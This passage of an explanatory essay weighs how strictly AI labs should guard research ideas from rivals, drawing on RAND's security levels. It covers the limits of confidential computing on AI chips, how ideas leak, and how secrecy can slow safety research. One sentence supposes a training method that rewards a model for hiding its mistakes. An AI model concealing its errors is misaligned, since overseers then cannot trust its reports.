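Hardware-protected processing, which combines confidential computing with remote attestation, would ideally let the researcher use the rival's agent without the rival's staff seeing her code. Thiergart and colleagues find that today's AI chips fall short of what level 5 requires. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some protections depend on a separate processor in the same machine.

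Chipmakers also don't claim to stop physical attacks on their hardware, which is a particular problem when the provider is a rival, because the rival or its cloud company houses the machines. Someone may also combine several permitted operations to get data out, and this problem is still unsolved. This safeguard may become much better, but new security features take years to design into chips, so a lab shouldn't rely on it yet for its most valuable ideas.

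### The case for guarding ideas less

The researcher's method may not stay secret for long whatever the lab does. California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a colleague who knows the method could join a rival next month. Other labs may also discover it independently, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders can infer some ideas from a product's behaviour. For example, once people had seen a model reason at length before answering, competitors knew that the approach worked.

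A rough calculation shows how much time is at stake. The same authors cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a method that saves 30% is worth about:

8 × log(0.7) / log(0.5) ≈ 4 months of ordinary progress.

If a method would reach rivals within two weeks through hiring, strict rules would protect very little. If it would otherwise stay secret for a year, the lab could use it in several models before anyone caught up. Aschenbrenner answered the claim that ideas always spread by pointing to trading firms. Someone could also explain these firms' best strategies in a short conversation, but many of the firms have kept them secret for years. They pay very well and have strict rules, so the comparison suggests that secrecy is possible but may require similar measures.

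Secrecy can also slow safety research. RAND gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of an idea that a thief would have valued before it was published. The technique made models more useful, but it also gave developers a way to make them follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. If its inventors had kept it secret, other labs would have had more trouble controlling their models. Because one idea can improve both usefulness and safety, a lab can't easily publish its safety ideas and hide the rest.

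Separation inside a lab causes a similar problem. A safety team that sees only a summary of a training method may not notice that the method rewards a model for hiding its mistakes. Outside evaluators need such details too. Publication reviews, which RAND's plan introduces at level 4, let a company hold back embarrassing findings as well as secrets. The plan includes protection for whistleblowers from level 2, which should help, but only when people already know enough to be worried. The plan takes no position on which ideas labs should guard, and it describes the question of whether it is better to share general improvements in AI as highly contested.

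Strict rules can also push staff toward riskier channels. Suppose researchers send a rival 1,000 sensitive prompts a week through a business account that bars training on them, and a ban stops 90% of them. If the other 100 go through personal phones, the rival receives far less material, but it may be able to train on what it receives, and the lab's software won't detect any of it. Some xAI engineers reportedly turned to personal accounts after losing access to Claude. Level 3 of RAND's plan forbids personal devices for AI research, but a lab can enforce that much more easily on its own network than in employees' homes.

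The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about measures that would damage productivity and company culture. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular lab's ideas were worth the disruption. The rule on outside coding assistants is one of the easier measures for a frontier lab to justify, because researchers can use in-house AI instead. It becomes much harder to justify if the in-house agent is poor, or if the lab applies the rule to everyone who writes code.
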